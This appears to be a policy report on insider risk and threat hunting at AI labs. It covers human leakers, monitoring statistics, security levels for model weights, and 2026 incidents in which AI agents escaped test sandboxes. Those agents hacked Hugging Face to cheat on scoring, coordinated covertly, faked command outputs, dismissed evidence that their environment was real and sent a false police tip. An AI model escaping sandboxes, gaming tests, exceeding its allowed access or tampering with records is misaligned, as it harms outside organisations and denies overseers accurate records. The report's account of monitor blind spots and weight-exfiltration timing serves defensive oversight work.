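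### How three insiders came to light

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a very large number of classified files and gave some of them to journalists. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), he was a disgruntled employee who received a reprimand two weeks before he began downloading. According to the Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. House panel slams former NSA contractor Snowden*, a contracting officer reprimanded him for going around the proper grievance procedure in a dispute about how to manage computer updates. The committee's *Snowden report highlights* dates the start of the mass downloading to 12 July 2012 and describes him searching NSA colleagues' network drives without permission.

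On this account, Snowden's managers saw the first signal in June 2012, and his mass downloading produced a second in July. The public learned of the theft from newspapers in June 2013, about 11 months after the downloading began and after Snowden had left the country.

The reprimand may not have been an early signal, because officials told Reuters in 2013 that the downloads had begun in April 2012, before the dispute. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputes the committee's account more broadly, and notes that much of the committee's explanation of how Snowden took the files was still secret. Even if the committee's dates are right, quarrels with managers are too common to justify an investigation by themselves, so the reprimand would have been useful only to someone who could also see the downloads.

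Jack Teixeira's colleagues at an Air National Guard intelligence unit, where he worked on computer systems, noticed his suspicious behaviour but did too little about it. Air Force memos that prosecutors later filed in court record that he was taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and that his superiors told him to stop. They warned him again in October, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. He kept his access throughout, and was posting secrets in an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, seven months after the first memo, when the documents had already spread online and into the news.

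The Air Force inspector general found that Teixeira alone was responsible for the leaks, but his unit had failed to act properly on at least four security incidents. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reports that his supervisors did not know he was posting the material and that the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people. More monitoring might have revealed what he was reading, but his superiors already knew enough to restrict his access.

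The case of Linwei Ding is the most relevant to AI labs, because his employer was monitoring its staff. Ding was a software engineer at Google who helped build the software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged file transfers, including those to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and ran a data loss prevention system. It also collected door-badge records and the IP addresses from which employees logged in, which automated tools and human analysts checked regularly. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal".

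Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. He copied text into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a month he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files and founded his own AI company in China, without telling Google about either firm.

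Google first noticed suspicious activity on or soon after 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. That day and on two others that week, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if he were there.

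The badge trick should have made an impossible-location alert more likely if Ding was connecting from China on those days, but the indictment doesn't mention one. He may have disguised his location or stayed offline, or there may have been an alert that nobody acted on.

Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as the head of a company at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Records of the theft had existed for up to 19 months, but nobody found them until Google had a reason from outside the network to look. If Google had kept its logs for only 90 days, as the agency in the SILENTSHIELD test did, it would probably not have found the uploads.

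The three-week delay also gave Ding time to download the stolen files to his own computer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he did this less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have done it after signing the statement. A search of his full history on 8 December would have revealed the earlier uploads in time to prevent the download. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken designs for chips, networks and data-centre software.

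These cases became public because the insiders got far, so they are weak evidence of how often monitoring works. An employer who stops an insider early has little reason to announce it. But ordinary checks of credit and criminal records would probably not have exposed any of the three, because the warning signs were in their behaviour at work or, for Ding, in his undeclared business.

A hunter could have searched Google's logs for everyone who had uploaded documents to a personal account. The results might well have included Ding, along with a great many employees who had saved a payslip or a training certificate.

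### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people when malicious insiders are rare. In a hypothetical company with 5,000 staff, five of them malicious, a monitor that flags 90% of the malicious staff and 1% of the innocent would flag about 50 innocent people and four or five malicious ones. Real systems are probably less accurate than this.

On average, the monitor flags 4.5 of the five malicious insiders and about 50 (1%) of the other 4,995 staff, so about 8% of the people it flags are malicious. With one malicious insider instead of five, that share falls below 2%. In general, the share is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of staff who are malicious, *t* is the share of malicious staff the monitor flags and *f* is the share of innocent staff it flags.

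A second check on the flagged people can improve this a great deal, but only if it is independent of the first, meaning that innocent people who fail the first check are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. The table shows what happens to the original 54 flags under different second checks.

| Second check | Guilty still flagged | Innocent still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
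|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Independent, and as accurate as the first | 4.1 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Independent but weaker (flags 80% of the guilty, 10% of the innocent) | 3.6 | 5 | 42% |
| Not independent (flags 90% of the guilty, but half of the innocent people already flagged) | 4.1 | 25 | 14% |

A lab can easily end up with the last row by accident. Suppose an engineer joins an urgent project, works late and opens hundreds of unfamiliar files. One program flags the late hours and another flags the files, but the project caused both. Asking the engineer's manager would be a better second check, because the manager knows about the project. In Ding's case, the evidence of the upload and of the investor conference came from completely different sources. Google accepted an innocent explanation for the upload, but acted within a day of learning about the conference.

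Each extra check also clears some guilty people. With two accurate checks, the company misses about one of its five insiders per round, compared with one every two rounds with the monitor alone. The second check examines only people the first has flagged, so it can't catch an insider the first missed.

Continuous vetting produces alerts at a similar rate to this hypothetical monitor. At 1.13 alerts per 100 people, a company of 5,000 would get about 56 alerts each quarter. If 2% of them were high risk, as at DHS, the company would get about one high-risk alert each quarter.

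### What labs do now

AI labs have begun hiring people who used to do this work for the government. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published in November. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and since August 2025 its head of corporate security has been Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA head.

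The labs are also restricting who can go where. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices, and has separated private meeting rooms from those that visitors use. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers make it harder to overhear a conversation or glance at a screen, but they do much less against someone like Ding, who had permission to see what he took.

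Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In a filing to investors before its stock-market listing in November 2026, it warned that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and said it expected this to continue. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure staff after they join.

False identities are a real threat, as Mandiant's cases of North Korean IT workers on victims' payrolls show. The obvious defence is to check identity before hiring, because afterwards the impostor has a real account and may do the job competently. Pressure on existing staff is harder to deal with, because the person changed after passing an honest check. Continuous vetting exists for that problem, but the government runs it for its own workforce and cleared contractors, so a lab can't simply enrol all its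 engineers.

Nobody outside the labs can tell how well their programmes work. The public accounts describe whom the labs have hired and what access they have restricted, but not how many insiders they have found or how many innocent people they have investigated.

### What monitoring costs staff

In the invented company, the monitor flags 50 innocent people each time it runs. If it runs monthly and flags a fresh random 1% each time, it will flag about 570 different innocent employees within a year, or one in nine. Most may never find out, but somebody will have looked through their files and messages, and some will have had an awkward interview or temporarily lost access to their work.

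Some mistakes remain even after careful investigation. Before the US government takes away a contractor's clearance, investigators examine the case, and lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals then check the government's written statement of reasons. The Information Security Oversight Office recorded that over a year these lawyers reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90, nearly 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate. A lab that monitors its staff would need some similar review to catch its own mistakes.

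Monitoring can also damage the trust it depends on. According to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022), continuous checks had produced 45,000 valid alerts about 31,000 people, and 40% of the alerts were new to the government. The government already knew about the other 60%, often because people had reported themselves or been reported by others. Staff who expect harsh treatment are likely to report less. The Air Force inspector general found that some of Teixeira's colleagues had deliberately held back details because they feared security officials would overreact.

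An employee gathering evidence of dangerous conduct by an AI lab may look much like a thief. Both read files outside their usual work and copy them, perhaps after an argument with a manager. A monitoring team that reports only to the lab's management could expose whistleblowers whom the law protects.

Monitoring is most useful and least intrusive when a lab limits it to the few people who can reach its most valuable files. Suppose only 500 of the 5,000 employees can reach the model weights, and three of the five malicious insiders are among them. Monitoring just those 500 would flag, on average, 2.7 malicious insiders and about five innocent people, so 35% of the flags would be right, compared with 8% when everyone is monitored. The other 4,500 employees would be left alone, but the lab would have no chance of catching the remaining two insiders this way, and they could still take code or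 research notes. For preventing theft of weights, this still looks like a worthwhile tradeoff, and cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 50 would probably help more than any improvement in the monitoring software.

### AI agents as insiders

Labs and governments now give AI agents accounts, files and tools, much as they would an employee. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that insider-risk programmes should therefore cover these agents. Most of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

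Their argument begins with the official definition, under which an insider has authorised access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. This doesn't require malice, so it can cover AI models whether or not they are capable of malice. AI agents have the access, since the US military already runs AI models on classified networks. Models have also done harmful things in tests, such as sabotaging tasks, trying to copy their own weights elsewhere and lying about what they had done. Yet most existing rules define an insider as a "person" or as "personnel", so a programme that follows them may have no procedure for AI agents.

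Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in conditions like those in which it will work, monitoring it continuously, and limiting the damage it could do if testing and monitoring both fail. They also want rules for when an agent should lose its access. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a contrived test may not do so in real use, although incidents with labs' own agents in 2026 make the concern less hypothetical. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but the gap in the rules is easy to verify.

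Calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. Much of what insider programmes look for has no equivalent in an agent. It has no debts or criminal record, and it doesn't resign or book a one-way flight abroad. Working at three in the morning and opening thousands of files in an hour are normal for it. It may run in several data centres at once, which makes an impossible-location alert meaningless. The threat of prison, which must deter some employees, has no obvious counterpart either.

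Five malicious people among 5,000 employees each stand out against thousands of honest colleagues. But 5,000 AI agents may all be copies of one model, and an instruction that leads one copy to misbehave will probably do the same to many others. Comparing an agent with its peers may therefore reveal nothing unusual. For the same reason, a second copy of the model is a poor independent check on the first.

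Telemetry remains useful, because a lab can record every command an agent gives and compare it with the agent's assigned task. The lab can also put the same agent through a tempting situation a thousand times before giving it access, which it could never do with an employee. These tests are useful only to the extent that the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested as it does in real use.

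## What AI labs' own monitoring caught and missed in 2026

During tests in 2026, AI agents at two labs broke into other organisations' computers. Both labs later published accounts of what their monitoring had recorded, and these accounts are the best public evidence of how well labs detect misconduct on their own systems. Catching the agents, like catching a human insider, required records, somebody to read them and somebody willing to act.

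### What OpenAI knew and when

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

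| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew and decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training, and left each other messages on a server meant for software packages | An internal team noticed both. OpenAI mentions no action in response. |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | An alarm went off. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
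| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | After another alarm, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, broke into Hugging Face from 11 July and downloaded four private code repositories | OpenAI lists no alarm in this period. |
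| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether this had affected its own data. |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research network | An alarm went off at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | | Responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. |

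The decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks like the biggest missed opportunity. The on-call staff had the main facts right, and OpenAI doesn't explain why they made that decision. A hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the alarm seem routine. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents responsible belonged to later runs and used a different flaw. But somebody would then have had to decide whether it was safe to start again.

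The responders' findings also did not reach the people in charge. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had seen it eight days before the server was rebuilt. OpenAI treated the takeover as a security flaw, which it fixed and reported to the software's maker. Two days later the tests were running again. OpenAI's account does not identify who approved the restart.

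The agents then had internet access for 11 days before the next alarm, on 19 July. That alarm concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own network, partly by agents running a different model. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and OpenAI linked the two attacks only when the companies compared findings. By then Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

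Even when OpenAI's security monitoring tool did raise an alarm, responders were slow compared with AI agents. In the five and a half hours before they began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's own sensors.

### Anthropic's search of its old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began searching on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

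In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. One model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was available. A third broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the incident.

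The search had missed some transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did). Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that tests AI models and investigates their misbehaviour. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which nobody had noticed for about seven months. SecurityWeek reported that the model had repeatedly tried to abandon its task after finding that it could not reach its target. Anyone who had read the transcript would probably have looked more closely, because agents rarely keep trying to give up.

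Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. The only serious incidents it found were the same four. They involved seven test runs, so fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts belonged to a serious incident. That is far lower than in the earlier example of a company monitoring its staff, where 8% of flags were correct.

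Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the records. In July, after a week's review, it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the environment was real, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. The July interpretation was the more flattering one. An outside team might have been more sceptical, though it could have made the same mistake if it had worked as quickly.

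These records went unread largely because Anthropic had not planned to read them all. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Its security work that spring had focused more on its own systems than on outside companies' test environments, where all four incidents happened.

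### The false police tip

A less harmful case took almost as long to come to light. On 18 July, Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website as though it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The message was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

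Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the message, the time it took to report it, and its entire search of 481 million transcripts. That search looked for internet access as a sign of trouble, but this model was meant to use live web pages, so access alone would not have made the case stand out.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on someone else's server or obtained data that should have required a token or payment. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

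### Where detection broke down

A lab can fail to catch misconduct because it has no record of it, because nobody reads the record, or because somebody gets a warning and does too little about it. The remedies are, respectively, more telemetry, more searching, and better decisions. An outside hunter can supply the searching but has less influence over the other two.

| Case | What failed | Could an outside hunter have helped? |
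|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Warning without enough action | Only by taking it to senior staff |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Warning without enough action | Only by taking it to senior staff |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Warning without enough action | Possibly, by objecting to the restart |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Unread record | Yes, with daily searches and a quick way to stop the test |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Unread records | Could have found them months earlier, but probably not prevented them |
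| False police tip | Probably an unread record | Probably not |

If Anthropic's four incidents are counted separately, six cases involved unread records and three involved warnings that led to too little action. The 5 July case is among the three because the tests restarted before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. That classification is debatable, because OpenAI did a great deal that day.

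None of the cases clearly involved a missing record, but this is weak evidence that the labs record enough. If an agent or a thief had left no trace, the lab would have found nothing to publish.

The unread records are the best argument for outside hunting. A hunter could have searched them for every test that was supposed to be offline but had contacted a public internet address. Anthropic's staff ran a similar search and found three incidents within a day. A weekly search would probably have revealed the January incident within days. It would usually have come too late to stop a run, though, because each of Anthropic's runs involved only 10 to 34 hours of active work. At OpenAI, the agents got back onto the internet three days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a daily search could have caught them in time.

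To run such a search, the hunter would have needed transcripts or network logs from the systems where the lab trains and tests its models. EDR data from staff laptops would not have helped. The hunter would also have missed anything the lab had not recorded. Since the attack, OpenAI has been adding sensors to its research machines and setting a common standard for monitoring them, which suggests that its coverage was uneven before.

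For the three warnings at OpenAI, the hunter's authority would have mattered more than its skill. An outsider watching on 27 June would have seen the same alarm as the on-call staff. It would have had less reason to want the test finished, but it would also have known less about what hacking tests normally look like and might have objected to many harmless ones. If its agreement with the lab had let it report directly to senior management, they could have learned about the message board before 7 July. If it could only report to the on-call team, the result might well have been the same.

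The false tip is a poor argument for outside hunting. A team looking for stolen weights or escaped agents probably wouldn't spend time on a single web form. The lab knew it was sending a model to random live websites, so it was in a much better position to check what the model submitted.

Outsiders had already affected what the labs found, without doing any hunting themselves. OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to find its first three incidents, and METR's planned investigation led it to find the fourth. Labs may search their own records more carefully when they expect outsiders to read them.

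### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and describes their access in unusual detail.

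OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the events in May and on 19 July, how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but otherwise the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided.

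OpenAI gave the outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

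On their first two visits, the outside investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They pointed out how incomplete this set was, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one for the third visit. They then substantially expanded and revised their report. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have published a less accurate account and might not have known what was wrong with it.

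The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they divided up the work of finding a way to cheat. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for the test answers.

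The researchers' most important finding for threat hunters was that agents had tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had faked the output of one or more commands, so the record no longer showed what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding, unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI handed over. A hunter would want a second record that the agents can't alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

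The researchers also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

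OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers state that the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their editing and redaction. An outside team that needs a lab's permission to return will always have some incentive to soften its criticism.

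A visit like this cannot replace continuous access, because it can happen only after somebody has discovered an incident. The researchers arrived knowing the victim, the dates and many of the terms to search for. Continuous hunters start without this information, but they can choose their own searches and see warnings while there is still time to act. They can also look at periods that the lab considers irrelevant, which at OpenAI would have included the time of the May sightings.

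The visit allowed deeper analysis than would be possible across a whole lab. The researchers' use of OpenAI's models cost roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost more than $140 billion, and reading only the 9.2 million that its first scan picked out would cost nearly $3 billion. A continuous hunter would have to rely on cheap searches and read only a tiny fraction of the results closely.

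METR has since asked for more access than OpenAI gave. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, provides some of the wider access METR wants. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

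### What the labs changed

OpenAI's automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of more of its models during training and testing, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI's main change is that it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It is also building a system to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

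The rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff let a test continue after a genuine warning. It might still fail in a similar case, depending on what counts as a false alarm. The staff in June knew the activity was real but apparently considered it acceptable for a hacking test, and under the new rule somebody could make the same judgement in 20 minutes and let the test continue. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviour staff must report upwards and who can stop a test, which should make this less likely.

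OpenAI's old monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI states that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that warning would have helped only if the team had acted on it.

Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks an agent's action if the agent appears to be escaping from a test, then ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also reviews more of its records afterwards, and has asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and to monitor the test while it runs.

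Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents it already knew about. The blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The monitors that read models' reasoning after the event would have missed the malicious software package, because they too accepted the model's written argument that it was in a simulation. OpenAI's new system also relies on reading models' reasoning, so it may have the same weakness. The result also suggests that monitors should check an agent's claims against independent evidence, such as a network log showing whether the agent was online.

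These results are encouraging, but both labs judged their new monitors mainly on incidents they had already studied. In a better test, a red team would stage an escape that the monitoring staff did not expect, and the lab would publish how long the staff took to stop it.

There is little evidence so far from real use. Anthropic ran its monitors over recent tests inside its own sandboxes and found several setup mistakes, but no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. Anthropic's October disclosures show that the company is finding and publishing smaller incidents, but the police tip came before the August changes, so it isn't evidence of whether those changes work. OpenAI's report gives no figures for how often staff have paused a test under the 30-minute rule or how many alerts turned out to be false. If false alarms are common, staff will be under pressure to dismiss alerts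 quickly. Anthropic found that this had already happened in a related system, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training tasks, and the tasks stayed in use too long.

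## What an outside hunter could do against theft of model weights

To steal model weights over a lab's network, a thief has to get in, reach the machines that hold the weights, gain read access, and copy the weights out. Each stage can leave traces for a hunter to find, but each also has controls that could stop the thief without a hunter. An outside hunter is most useful where those controls are weak and the traces appear early enough to act on.

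### The stages of a theft

The US research institute RAND (2024) listed 38 methods that could contribute to a theft of weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them. One method uses a doctored USB cable that costs $180 and can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

At the entry stage, a hunter might find a login from an unfamiliar device or a program that no other machine at the lab runs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists controls that would stop many break-ins without a hunter. Staff log in with physical security keys, which don't work on a fake login page, and their computers run only software the company has approved. But a spy hired under a false name would receive a genuine key and an approved laptop.

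An intruder who controls one laptop still has to find a way to the weights, usually by trying new machines and collecting other people's passwords. This search is probably the hunters' best opportunity to catch the intruder, because it can take weeks and doesn't look like most people's work. Labs can make the search harder by dividing the network into sections with little traffic between them. Anthropic also makes holders of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon stops working.

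A thief who reaches the weights might leave behind an access request that matches no current project, or a new copy of the file in an unusual place. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve access, and the system rejects requests from outside approved parts of the network even if the credentials are valid. RAND also recommends that authorised staff reach the weights only through software that lets them use the model but makes copying difficult.

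A person or AI agent who works with the weights every day can skip the first two stages, which leaves hunters much less to find before the copying begins. Anthropic acknowledges that it occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access, which increases the risk of exposing data.

Copying the weights out over the network shows up as a large flow of outgoing data, unless the thief disguises it or spreads it out. Limiting the outgoing rate slows the theft even if nobody notices it. Neither monitoring nor limiting network traffic helps if the thief carries the weights out on a drive. To prevent that, a lab needs guards, searches and a ban on personal devices near the machines.

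### How long the copying takes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them, accepting a slightly worse model. The right-hand column of the table shows the figures if compression shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size.

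| Outgoing rate | Full file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days |

At the fastest rate, even a daily search will probably find the theft only after it is over. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests after the alarm on 19 July, long enough to send out two full copies at that rate. At 10 megabits per second, a daily search has about nine chances to catch the full file while it is being sent, but it could miss the compressed one.

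Hunting therefore helps mainly before the copying starts, while the thief is still looking for the weights. A cap on outgoing data gives the hunters more time, and a low enough cap might prevent the theft without them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cap that the hardware enforces, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it. The standard is a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs.

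The cap works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave each day. Suppose a model used internally at a lab writes one billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each. That is 4 gigabytes a day, so with a cap at that level the one-terabyte file would take 250 days to leave. A thief who used the whole allowance would also cut off the model's users, and somebody would notice. But if the same model served the public and wrote a trillion tokens a day, the cap would have to be 4 terabytes a day, and the weights could leave in six hours.

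This may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so strongly about caps. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and little burden, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and severely disrupt legitimate work. A cap looks most promising for unreleased models, which are often a lab's most capable ones.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to resist. Each level includes the measures of those below it. The table shows the monitoring each level adds.

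| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Monitoring it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs of all sensitive interactions with the weights, and a check on how many copies exist |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automatic detection of unusual activity, human review of sensitive interactions, and frequent "compromise assessment" |
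| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Logs that hardware protects from tampering, and continuing compromise assessment of every device with access |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new monitoring measures, but complete isolation of the weights and supervised access for everyone |

A compromise assessment is a search for signs that an intruder is already inside, so it is close to threat hunting. On this scale, a lab needs something like hunting even to resist criminal gangs. Against the strongest attackers, RAND mainly adds isolation, which means removing ways in and out rather than monitoring them more closely.

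Published estimates of the labs' security in 2026 differ slightly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how labs protect their internal models, describes it as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that labs could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 in two to three years, and that SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. Some of this group work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, so they could gain from the view that labs have a long way to go.

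The two estimates are compatible if labs have most but not all of the SL3 measures. Outsiders can't check whether this is so, because neither estimate comes from an audit. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied what developers publish about their safeguards. They found a fair amount about access controls and monitoring, but nothing about who sets the policies those controls enforce.

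Anthropic's account suggests that it falls short of SL3 on insiders. In April 2026 it said its security programme protects against most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who can, for example, chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

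The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers any insider who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal a model. Controls such as the two-person rule still apply to them, but Anthropic does not claim those controls are enough.

### The case for a government hunter

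Governments know most about the attackers that Anthropic leaves out. Intelligence agencies learn which servers and tools foreign hackers use, partly by spying on them, and keep much of this secret so that the hackers don't change their methods. Gekker and colleagues point out that labs have limited access to this information. A government hunter could search a lab's records for indicators that the lab's own staff may not have access to.

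An outside hunter could also compare several labs. State hackers share tools and coordinate their campaigns, while defenders often work alone. Suppose a harmless server has a 1% chance of looking suspicious at each of three labs. If the labs' reasons for suspicion are unrelated, the chance that it looks suspicious at all three is one in a million, so a server flagged by all three deserves immediate attention. The calculation fails if the labs share a supplier whose server looks suspicious to all of them, but the hunter could check for that. CISA made a similar connection between two civilian agencies in the Salt Typhoon case.

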